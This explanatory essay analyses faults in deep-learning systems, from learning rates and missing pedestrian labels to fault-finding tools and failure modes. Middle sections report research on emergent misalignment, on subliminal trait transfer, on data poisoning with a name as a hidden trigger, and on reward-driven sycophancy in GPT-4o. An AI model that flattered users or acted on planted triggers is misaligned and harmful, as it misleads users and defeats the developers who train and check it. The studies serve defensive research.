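A reviewer could catch this fault by reading the design, but a missing activation function is not always a fault. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) reports an interview with a developer whose speech recogniser improved after a switch from curved activation functions to linear ones. Another interviewee had assumed that each half of a network needed at least four layers, but got better results with about half as many.

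### A learning rate that is too high

The step size η in training is also called the learning rate. Its effect is easiest to see on a loss with a single weight,

L(w) = (a/2)w²

which is lowest at w = 0. The number a is the curvature, and a larger a means a narrower valley with steeper sides. The gradient is aw, so one training step gives

w ← w − ηaw = (1 − ηa)w

Each step multiplies the weight by the same factor. The weight shrinks towards zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η to be below 2/a. Above that limit, each step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it than it started.

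*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) gives an example with two directions, whose curvatures are 20 and 1, and a learning rate of 0.11. In the flatter direction, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.11 × 1 = 0.89, so training converges. In the steeper direction, each step multiplies it by 1 − 0.11 × 20 = −1.2, so a weight that starts at 1 goes to −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, and its size passes 9,000 after 50 steps. Training converges in both directions only if the learning rate is below 2/20 = 0.1, so a rate of 0.09 would have worked.

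Developers can't simply calculate the stability limit for a real network, because its curvature changes as it trains. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, explains why training on the whole training set at every step pushes the largest curvature to 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The network therefore ends up at the limit for whatever rate the developers picked. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports that real training typically remains stable while the simplified formula diverges quickly.

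Developers notice when training diverges because the loss explodes. The harm from an unsuitable learning rate is harder to notice if training doesn't diverge. One developer told Humbatova and colleagues that changing the rate by a factor of 10 or 100 shifted accuracy by up to 10% to 15%. The loss function can also be at fault. Another developer needed a more balanced one because the model predicted one class very well and the rest badly.

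### Pedestrians labelled as background

If the people who drew the boxes missed 20% of the pedestrians at random, only 80% of the pedestrians have a box. Among image patches that look alike to the network, a share p truly show a pedestrian, but only 0.8p have a box. With the usual losses, the network learns to give these patches a score of 0.8p.

The car acts on scores of at least 0.5, and 0.8p reaches 0.5 only when p is at least 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The detector therefore misses every pedestrian in patches whose true probability is between 0.5 and 0.625. Among 1,000 patches with p = 0.6, for example, 600 show a person but only 480 have a box. The network gives all 1,000 a score of 0.48, so the car does not respond to any of the 600 people.

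If the omissions are random, the developers can repair this without retraining by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. But people who draw boxes are more likely to overlook some pedestrians than others. If they left out 60% of wheelchair users, the scores for wheelchair users would be 0.4p. Even a wheelchair user in plain view, with p = 1, would score only 0.4, so the detector would miss all of them at the original threshold.

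A test may hide much of the problem if the same people labelled the test pictures. Of 100 wheelchair users in the test, 60 would have no box, so the test would count the detector's failure to detect them as correct. The developers would see 40 misses instead of 100.

Missing labels on this scale are realistic. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of the pedestrian annotations in KITTI, a well-known set of street images for self-driving research, were missing or inaccurate. That figure includes inaccurate annotations, so the share of pedestrians with no box is lower.

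### A catalogue of 92 fault types

To find out which faults developers encounter, Humbatova and colleagues read 1,059 items about TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch, three popular frameworks for building neural networks. Of these, 477 were discussions on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and the rest were bug reports and code changes on GitHub. Only 149 items concerned faults specific to deep learning.

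The researchers suspected that such sites mostly attract questions about code, so they also interviewed 20 people, half of them researchers and half practitioners. The interviews added 226 mentions of faults and 27 types that had not come up before. The result was 375 instances of 92 types, in five top categories:

| Category | Example | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A network type meant for sequences, where the task needed one meant for images | Topology |
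| Training | Unsuitable learning rate or loss; wrong labels; pictures not scaled before training | Learning algorithm, training set, or the code that prepares the data |
| Tensors and inputs | A layer receives a 5 × 5 array of numbers instead of a 5 × 10 one | Code |
| GPU usage | The program refers to the wrong graphics processor | Code |
| API | A call to a framework function is missing | Code |

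Another 21 developers then answered a survey that divided the taxonomy into 15 groups. For each of 13 groups, at least half of the developers had encountered the faults. Problems with training data had affected 95% of them.

The mix of faults differed considerably between the online material and the interviews. Arrays of the wrong shape came up 21 times online and 5 times in the interviews. Wrong labels came up once online and 12 times in the interviews, and a shortage of training data came up only in the interviews, 14 times. Humbatova and colleagues explain that developers can't usually solve a training problem by asking about it on Stack Overflow. Online bug reports therefore underrepresent some faults, as outage logs do.

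The taxonomy does not show what share of all faults is specific to machine learning, because the researchers deliberately left out general programming bugs. But in their first random sample of 100 items from machine-learning projects, 97 had nothing to do with deep learning. This hints that the share is small, which fits the operators' experience that most faults in such systems are conventional.

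### Programming mistakes in machine-learning code

Nine of the 15 survey groups are specific to machine learning under the division that Salay and colleagues use. Four concern the topology, three the learning algorithm, and two the training data and its preparation. Most of the others are ordinary programming mistakes in machine-learning code. For instance, an array of the wrong shape is much like a function call with the wrong number of arguments.

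None of the 92 types is a change to the weights of a finished model, which supports treating the change in the neuron's connection as a fault of the underlying software or hardware.

Some faults are hard to classify as either conventional or specific to machine learning. The most frequent type in the taxonomy, with 33 mentions, is a missing step in preparing the data, such as scaling pixel values to a standard range. The fix is often a line of code, but whether a model needs the step depends on the model and the data. An ordinary coding mistake can also, like a bad label, raise no error. One developer had loaded data with the channels in the wrong position and could not understand how the program "even ran but it did".

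The survey also suggests that faults specific to machine learning are not always hard to fix. Of the developers who had met problems with training data, 78% said that finding and fixing them took a lot of effort. The figure was 44% for settings such as the learning rate, 11% for activation functions, and zero for arrays of the wrong shape. Each percentage comes from at most 20 people, but the gap between training data and network topology is large.

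Newer topologies bring new coding mistakes. *Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks* (Jahan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examines 555 faults in networks that use attention, the mechanism a language model uses to calculate how strongly to relate one word to another. Humbatova's categories covered 27.6% of the faults, and another 20.4% were general programming errors. The remaining 52% fitted no existing taxonomy.

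We can't conclude from this that half of the faults are specific to machine learning in the sense of the 2017 argument. Jahan and colleagues searched for reports that mentioned attention, which favours faults of this kind, and many of the new types are mistakes in code. In their opening example, a language model saves earlier calculations to work faster, but the program fails to update the positions of new words. The model then relates the wrong words to each other without any warning. An engineer can fix this in the code without changing the weights.

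### Rewards that favour the wrong answers

The loss or reward is part of the learning algorithm, and it has caused some documented faults in large language models. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model was trained. The model writes several answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

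An invented example shows how that can happen. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight k and the main signal has weight 1 − k, the totals are

frank: 0.8(1 − k) + 0.3k  flattering: 0.5(1 − k) + 0.9k

The frank answer wins by 0.75 to 0.54 at k = 0.1, but the flattering one wins by 0.66 to 0.60 at k = 0.4. The order changes at k = 1/3. The fault is in the balance between the four scores, each of which can be accurate.

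Each of the changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined update also looked good in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it three days later.

A year later the company traced its models' new habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to another reward. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate for all other responses. The reward for sounding nerdy had given higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked.

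OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but the habit also grew when that personality was off. One likely explanation is that OpenAI reused model-written answers as training examples, which would turn a fault in the reward into a fault in the training set. OpenAI had to filter creature words out of the data as well as remove the reward. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI also added an instruction against goblins to that model's prompt in Codex.

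### Narrow training data with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a trained model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained security holes. The model learned to write insecure code and also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

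Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it after training on bad advice about health, law and several other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice, which reviewers would find harder to spot, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

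Models fine-tuned on health advice became misaligned when 25% of the examples were wrong, and models fine-tuned on code did when 75% were. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. On their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the imitation of malicious characters, because such characters are likely to give it, and the model takes on their other habits too. In support, they found a pattern of internal activity that is strongest on quotes from morally dubious characters. Increasing it made the original model misaligned, and reducing it made the fine-tuned models better behaved.

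Fine-tuning the misaligned model on secure code for only 35 steps removed nearly all of the misalignment, and fine-tuning it on correct health advice worked almost as well.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, dispute how general emergent misalignment is. They trained 12 openly available models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both runs. Copies saved during training showed that the models had learned, on average, 93% of the task before the misalignment appeared, so developers could avoid most of it by stopping earlier. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its previous value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They conclude that emergent misalignment is "an avoidable training artifact".

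These results make the cause harder to classify. The insecure examples are a fault in the training set, but most of the misalignment would not have occurred if the model had been trained on them at a lower learning rate. An analyst could reasonably record either the data or the learning algorithm as the cause.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the insecure code, a reviewer who knew enough about security could at least identify the bad examples. That is not possible with subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the procedure:

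1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Each list is a valid answer to the request for numbers. The trait seems to depend on small differences in which digits the teacher tends to produce. One group of researchers found that the effect disappeared when training skipped the digits on which teacher and student would have differed. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences also pass between models that process images.

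Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It was strongest for certain settings of LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The rate before training was 8.9%.

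### Poisoned data that needs clean data

An attacker can also plant harmful examples in a training set, which is called data poisoning. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean data makes the poison work, though one would expect clean data to dilute it.

One of their experiments used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in the corner of each and labelled them all as 7. The training data also contained the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, without the patch and with correct labels. After training, they added the patch to test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the network mistook 9.8% of them for a 7. When they also included 9,000 ordinary pictures of 0 to 4 with correct labels in the training data, the share rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network almost never made this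 mistake.

In the poisoned examples, the patch always appears with the shapes of the digits 0 to 4, so either could be what makes a picture a 7. The clean pictures show the same shapes with other labels, which leaves the patch as the explanation. Adding more pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 in their place lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the quantity of data alone was not the reason.

The effect was larger in a language model. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on 5,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model that had instructions to answer in German. Every request for these lists contained the name Michael. Trained on these lists alone, the student never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that a teacher without that instruction had produced for requests with other names or no name, the student gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the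 others.

They offer a simple formula for the share L of the trait that the student picks up when it meets the trigger, which here is the name:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). The trigger constant is much larger because the trigger is a name, which is only a small part of the text. With the illustrative values a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/31.3, or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to about 76%.

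The formula is only a sketch, and it does not explain why one of the models learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. The experiments also used small models and purpose-built data, but they show that testing one batch of data at a time can miss a fault. A company that trained a trial model on only the 5,000 lists, or only the 100,000, would have found nothing wrong.

### Whether these are familiar design faults

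The usual reason for treating such faults as new, given in *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022), is that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its training data, settings and optimiser, which creates types of bug that traditional software does not have. In all the cases above, the training program can run exactly as written, and the effect appears only after training. In some of them, no single line of code or training example is wrong.

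An engineer could reply that conventional software has all of this too. Leaving out an activation function is a design fault, and the proof about XOR reveals it before any training. A learning rate of 0.11 where the limit is 0.1 is a wrong configuration value, like a wrong tyre size in the car's settings. A bad measurement in the tables that engine software uses is a data fault. Balancing two reward signals resembles any requirement that weighs comfort against safety. Conventional software has a similar delay, since source code does nothing until a compiler has translated it. Salay and colleagues make this argument about faults in a reward function.

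The reply is convincing for the topology, whose faults the developers in the survey also found fairly easy to correct. A wrong setting is an equally familiar kind of fault, though the developers found it harder to correct. The reply is weaker for training data, because the effects of training are harder to predict than those of compiling. A compiler is supposed to preserve the meaning of each line, so an engineer who finds a wrong line can usually work out what the finished program will do. But nobody could have worked out from the car-maintenance advice in the training data that the model would recommend robbing a bank.

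The same fault may also affect one training run but not the next. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code in two runs, intending to change only the random numbers used in training, and three of the models became misaligned in one run but not the other. Developers who find bad examples in a training set therefore have to retrain the model without them, probably more than once, to show that those examples caused the wrong outputs.

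## Tools for finding faults that ordinary debugging misses

In 2017, Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 require special tools for finding faults in ML components. Researchers have since built many. Whether engineers need these tools depends on how well they can explain the 194 missed pedestrians with ordinary debugging, and on whether the new tools would help them explain more.

Programmers often start debugging with a stack trace, the list of function calls that were running when a program crashed. The detector doesn't crash when it misses someone, so there is no stack trace to read. Code coverage measures what share of a program's lines the tests have run. For the speed program, measuring coverage would have revealed that no test reached the branch after a sensor restart. But the detector does the same multiplications for every picture, so testing it on one picture covers nearly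 all of its code.

A unit test compares an output with a known right answer. When a unit test of the speed program fails, a programmer can follow the calculation to the first wrong value. The detector's developers can write a unit test for a picture of a wheelchair user, and it will fail. But nobody specified what the values between the picture and the box should be, and millions of weights contributed to the score, so the failed test only confirms that the detector missed the person.

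Unit tests are more useful for the program that trains the model. Before training, a network that sorts pictures into ten classes should give each class a probability of about 0.1, so the usual loss should start near −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. If it starts at 9, something is wrong. Developers can also train on one small batch and see whether the network can fit it. The network without an activation function would fail this check, because its loss on the four combinations of coat and wall never falls below 0.25. *torchtest2* (2026) presents a tool that runs unit-style checks before training and describes an earlier library, The Deep Checker, that tests the initial loss and the fit to a single batch.

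### Three kinds of fault finder

NeuraLint looks for faults without training anything. Nikanjam, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations*, describe three steps:

1. NeuraLint reads the source code and turns it into a graph of the layers, loss, optimiser and data.
2. It searches the graph for violations of 23 rules, such as a layer with weights but no non-linear activation function.
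3. It attaches a fault code to each place where it finds a violation.

The rule about activation functions would catch the fault in the coat-and-wall network. Another rule forbids starting all the weights at the same value. Neurons that start out identical give the same output and receive the same correction, so they stay identical, and a layer of 100 neurons can do no more than a single neuron.

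NeuraLint found 64 faults and design weaknesses in 34 real programs, with a recall of 70.5% and no false alarms. Some of its rules are only conventions, though, so it would have warned the developer whose speech recogniser improved with linear activation functions. It also can't check whether a learning rate or a training set suits the task, because the source code doesn't show that.

AUTOTRAINER, a tool by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, monitors the numbers during training instead. It looks for five problems, including vanishing gradients. The sigmoid, an older activation function, has a slope of at most 0.25. The gradient for an early layer is multiplied by one such slope for each layer after it, so ten layers scale it by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. The early weights then hardly change, and no error message appears.

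According to *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024), when AUTOTRAINER finds such a symptom, it tries a list of remedies in order, such as a different activation function or a lower learning rate. After each one, it trains the model a little longer to check whether the symptom has gone. This can work without anyone knowing the cause.

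DeepFD learns to link symptoms to faults from examples instead of using hand-written rules. Its developers planted up to five faults in each of a set of working programs, trained all the versions and recorded how the loss, weights and gradients changed during training. They summarised each run in 160 numbers and trained three simple classifiers to infer the faults from them. To diagnose a new program, DeepFD trains it 20 times and reports every fault type that any of the classifiers predicts. It can detect only five types: a wrong loss, optimiser, learning rate, activation function or number of passes through the data.

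### An independent comparison

Tools tend to do well in their own developers' tests. DeepDiagnosis, another monitor, identified 87% of the faulty models in one such test. Humbatova and colleagues, who had built none of the tools, ran four of them on the same 22 faults, 13 planted and nine taken from Stack Overflow questions. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues later gave the same faulty programs to GPT-4 (*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, 2025).

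In the table, recall is the share of the true fault types that a tool reported, and precision is the share of the reported types that were correct.

| Tool | Method | Recall | Precision | Recall with alternative fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | Classifiers trained on faulty programs | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| NeuraLint | Rules applied to the source code | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | Rules and monitoring | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
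| DeepDiagnosis | Monitoring | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | Language model reads the program | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

The last column takes into account that different changes can repair the same model. If the learning rate is too low, for example, training for longer may help as much as raising it. The researchers searched for alternative fixes by changing one setting at a time and training each version ten times. They kept every version that did at least as well as the known fix, which left an average of 69 versions for a planted fault and 28 for a real one. Conventional faults can also have more than one fix. A programmer could, for example, put the missing multiplication by 3.6 in the brake controller. But when a model has dozens of equally good fixes, two engineers could enter different causes in an FMEA and both be right.

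DeepFD may have outperformed the other three older tools partly because it names several fault types at once. For nine of the planted faults, the known cause was among the five types DeepFD can report. It named three types on average and included the known one in four of the nine cases. Three types picked at random would include it in five or six. UMLAUT's answers were often uninformative. It recommended a particular activation function for the last layer in 20 of the 22 programs, and most of these already used it. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) likewise reports that UMLAUT flagged the activation functions of every program tested.

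GPT-4 also listed about four fault types in each answer, but four random picks from the study's 16 types would include a given fault only a quarter of the time. GPT-4 named all 13 planted faults. Its recall on the real ones was 0.62, although its training data may have included the Stack Overflow answers. The planted faults were probably easier because they were single changes to small models for well-known datasets, where an odd setting stands out. Language models have become much better at programming since GPT-4, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

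Kim and colleagues also compared tools for repairing models. Trying settings at random often worked better than AUTOTRAINER, while GPT-4 did better than either.

DeepFD took less than five minutes on average and about 13 minutes at most, but all 22 programs were small. Training a full-size pedestrian detector 20 times would take much longer. None of the 22 faults was a wrong or missing label.

### How TrainCheck infers its rules

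In 2022 the company Hugging Face trained the language model BLOOM on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. The software split most layers between GPUs but gave each GPU its own copy of some small layers, and these copies had to stay identical. Because of a bug, the software limited the size of these layers' gradients on only the first GPU, so the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and ten days passed before anyone noticed.

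Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, built TrainCheck to catch such silent faults. It checks invariants, which are rules that should hold throughout training, such as "these copies are equal". Tools that infer invariants for conventional programs have existed since the 1990s, but they look for simple relations between variables, for example that one is always larger than another. TrainCheck works as follows:

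1. It runs a few training programs that work correctly, such as official tutorials, and logs function calls and changes to the model and optimiser.
2. It generates possible rules from templates. One template is that two variables have equal values, and another is that certain functions run in a fixed order.
3. It searches the log for cases where each possible rule holds and cases where it fails.
4. It looks for a precondition that is true whenever the rule holds and false whenever it fails. If it finds none, it discards the rule.
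5. During a new training run, it checks each rule whenever the precondition is met, and reports violations.

The fourth step made it possible to catch the BLOOM fault. In the log, weights on different GPUs differed in 38 cases for every one in which they were equal, because most layers were split. A method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded the rule that the weights should be equal. A sample run on two GPUs was enough for TrainCheck to infer that this rule holds for layers the software marks as not split.

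TrainCheck detected 18 of the 20 real silent faults that the researchers reproduced, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. In the small reproduction of the BLOOM fault, the limit first applied in the second step and TrainCheck reported the problem in the third. Monitors of the loss, accuracy and gradients caught only two of the 20, both cases in which the model had stopped learning. For the 18 faults TrainCheck detected, its reports identified the exact cause of ten and came close for the other eight. One of the two faults it missed was a miscalculated number of steps that ended training too early.

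When TrainCheck had learned from five or six samples, fewer than 2% of its rules raised a false alarm on programs without known faults. A developer may still have many reports to read. In one investigation, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 were real, and 33 of the real ones were reports that the function that updates the weights had never run. TrainCheck usually added less than 2% to the running time, but it added up to 60% for very small models.

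These results partly support the 2017 argument, because most of the faults that TrainCheck caught were ordinary mistakes in code. Jiang and colleagues also traced the origins of 88 silent faults and found that 32% were in the user's code, 32% in the training framework and 12% in hardware. TrainCheck applies an old idea from conventional debugging to a new kind of program. It isn't meant to find a badly chosen learning rate, and it can't check whether a label is right.

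A related method in *TTrace* (2025) compares a training program's intermediate values with those of a trusted reference program, allowing for rounding differences. Few developers seem to use such checks yet. Jiang and Huang (2026) say in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* that monitoring of AI training still relies on coarse, noisy signals.

### Planting faults on purpose

The planted faults in the comparison came from a tool for mutation testing, a method that originated in conventional software. A tester makes a small change to a program, such as replacing 3.6 with 3.5, and runs the tests again. If a test fails, it has "killed" the changed program, which is called a mutant. If none fails, the tests are too weak to detect that kind of mistake.

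A tester can plant a fault before training a model, for example by changing some labels, but altering the weights of a finished model is much quicker. Salay and colleagues were referring to altered weights when they listed fault injection among the techniques that work on neural networks without adaptation.

One failed test is enough to kill a mutant of the speed program, but not a mutant of the detector. Suppose the unchanged detector misses between 1.8% and 2.2% of pedestrians, depending on the random numbers used in training. If a mutant misses 2.2% after a single training run, the tester can't tell whether the planted fault made any difference. The tester therefore has to train both versions several times and compare the two groups.

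Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, used this approach to test whether mutants resemble real faults. They trained each version five times and paired the runs. A picture's killing probability is the share of pairs in which the correct model gets the picture right and the faulty one gets it wrong. Here is an invented example with four pictures:

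| Picture | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Coupling strength measures how much the pictures that reveal the mutant also reveal the real fault. It equals the sum of the smaller values divided by the mutant's sum, here 1.2/2.0 = 0.6. Similarity also accounts for pictures like D, which reveal only the real fault. It equals the sum of the smaller values divided by the sum of the larger ones, here 1.2/3.0 = 0.4.

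Across 86 real faults, mutants planted before training had the highest median coupling in 56 cases and the highest median similarity in 64, counting ties in their favour. But even these mutants were not very realistic, with a median similarity of only about 0.15 to 0.25 for each type of planted change. Both measures were lower for the 19 faults in training data than for faults in programs, so a tool that finds planted data faults may do worse on real ones.

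### How realistic the "real" faults are

Collections of real faults have problems of their own. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026, first published in 2024) checked 305 faults from five collections against their sources. Only 47 (15.4%) used realistic data and matched the original report in their faulty code, fix and training data.

In one case, a developer asked why a model predicted zero whenever the right answer was negative. The cause was an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The people who compiled the collection didn't have the developer's data, so they took the right answers printed in the question, arranged them in eight columns and trained the model on those.

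Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce 90 faults, dropping the conditions on data for faults that concern only array shapes. They reproduced 49, and 46 of these behaved the same way in all 20 runs.

This also weakens the comparison of fault finders, because two of its nine real faults come from posts that the later study uses as examples of unrealistic faults. In one, the training data contains only rows of ones and rows of zeros. In the other, the developer rescaled the wrong data, probably because of a typo, but the recorded fix also changes two activation functions and the batch size. A tool that named only the developer's actual mistake would have had a recall of one third for this fault.

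### Finding bad examples in a training set

Most methods for finding wrong labels use a model to check the data. Developers split the training set into, say, five parts, train a model on four and use it to score the fifth. They repeat this until every example has a score from a model that did not train on it. People then recheck the examples where score and label disagree most. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used a refined version of this method and estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong.

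The method works best when the mistakes are scattered. If 20% of the boxes are missing at random, a clearly visible pedestrian without a box still scores about 0.8. A missing box counts as 0 and a correct box as 1, so the disagreement is 0.8 and the picture goes near the top of the list. If boxes are missing for 60% of wheelchair users, however, wheelchair users score only about 0.4. The disagreement is then 0.4 where the box is missing and 0.6 where it is present, so the method ranks the correct labels as more suspicious than the wrong ones.

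Training-data attribution starts from a wrong output and looks for the training examples that caused it. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov et al., 2016) was an early paper to treat this as debugging. Given misclassified test examples, its method uses a measure from Judea Pearl's theory of causation to find the errors in the training data most likely to be responsible.

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to remove it and train again, but for a million examples that means a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. For a model with one weight, removing one of N examples changes the loss on a test picture by about

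h × g / (N × a)

where g is the slope of the removed example's loss, h is the slope of the test picture's loss and a is the curvature of the average loss. With g = 2, h = −3, a = 0.5 and N = 10,000, the test loss falls by 0.0012, so the example was slightly harmful. In a real network, a becomes a table with a row and a column for every weight, which is far too large to calculate exactly.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) used approximations to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. The influence on a typical answer was spread over many training texts, so usually no small group of texts accounted for it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024) searched a training set of more than 160 billion tokens. Its attribution method was better than earlier ones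 at finding texts that influenced an answer, but a conventional keyword search was better at finding texts that stated the relevant fact.

Checking examples one at a time also misses harm that depends on a combination of examples, as with the poisoned data that worked only after Clarke and colleagues added clean data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

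### Which faults have working tools

The evidence is strongest for tools that find mistakes in the training program. Their methods are mostly familiar ones: code analysis, unit tests, invariants and comparison with a trusted version. For faults in network structure and training settings, a language model can give developers a good list of possible causes, at least for small programs, but they still have to retrain the model to find out which one matters. In training sets, tools can find scattered wrong labels, but no tool described here reliably finds consistently wrong labels or examples that do harm only in combination.

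Salay and colleagues were therefore right to ask for new tools, although the need is greatest for tools that find faults in data. A team that runs TrainCheck during training could justify a good detection rating in an FMEA for "copies of a layer drift apart". "Labels missing for most wheelchair users" would need a poor rating, unless somebody carefully labels a new set of pictures of wheelchair users and measures the miss rate on them.

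## Whether "incorrect output" is one failure mode or many

An FMEA of the emergency brake would list missing labels for wheelchair users as a cause. Analysts could record the resulting failure mode as "incorrect output", the only one that Salay and colleagues recognised for ML components in 2017, or as something narrower, such as "no box delivered for a wheelchair user". The choice matters because analysts work out the effect and its severity from the failure mode. "Incorrect output" covers both marking a lamp post as a pedestrian, which makes the car brake unnecessarily, and failing to mark a pedestrian, which makes it drive on.

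### Failure modes of conventional software

Avižienis and colleagues sort the failures of any computer system from several viewpoints. The content of an output can be wrong, or it can arrive too early or too late. When content and timing are both wrong, the output has either halted or become erratic. For the speed program in a car travelling at 72 km/h, these failures might look as follows:

| Kind of failure | Example |
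|---|---|
| Content | Program delivers 20 |
| Early | Program delivers 72 before the brake controller is ready to read it |
| Late | Program delivers 72 half a second later, when the car has already slowed down |
| Halt | Program keeps delivering 72 after the car has stopped, or delivers nothing |
| Erratic | Program delivers random numbers at irregular times |

Each of these failures can come with or without a warning. If the program signals that the speed it reports is unreliable, the controller can switch to the satellite speed. A failure can also be consistent, appearing the same to every person or component that uses the output, or inconsistent. A driver who sees 72 on the dashboard has no reason to suspect that the brake controller has received 20. Five kinds of failure, each with or without a warning and either consistent or inconsistent, make up to 20 combinations, not counting differences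 in the severity of the consequences.

In *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis* (2020), Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues merged eight earlier lists of software failure modes into one. They give the total as 29, but their tables contain 28. Six concern how a function does its work, seven concern how functions interact, four concern timing and eleven concern the value delivered. They say "incorrect value" would cover most of the modes but is often too generic, so they divide it into values that are too high, too low, zero or the opposite of the right one.

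The speed program shows why this helps. A speed that is too low or zero makes the car brake too late, but one that is too high makes it brake earlier than necessary, and a lorry behind may run into it. If only the sign is wrong, the braking distance is still correct, because the formula v²/2a squares the speed.

Thieme and colleagues applied their list to a small program that helps the operator of an underwater robot avoid collisions. One of its functions fetches the robot's position, orientation and a few other data from a database. They recorded 36 failures for this function alone, and they left out further wrong values. An orientation error of 15 degrees has a separate row from one of 30 degrees because the two can carry different risks.

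The list of failure modes even covers the missed pedestrian, since the detector outputs a list of boxes and one of the value-related modes is a list with too few elements. But this mode doesn't prompt an analyst to ask how far away the pedestrian was.

### Which misses matter

Two of the three authors of the 2017 argument later worked on this question. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, describe a perception task as a function T that gives the right output for every input. A misperception is an input x together with an output y for which

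y ≠ T(x)

This is "incorrect output" written in symbols. However, they note that some misperceptions are harmless, such as missing a distant vehicle, so they group misperceptions into patterns. A pattern is a set of drives that each contain some misperceptions. For example, FN₂₀ denotes a false negative (a missed object) within 20 metres of the car, and 30FN₂₀ denotes all drives in which this happens at least 30% of the time.

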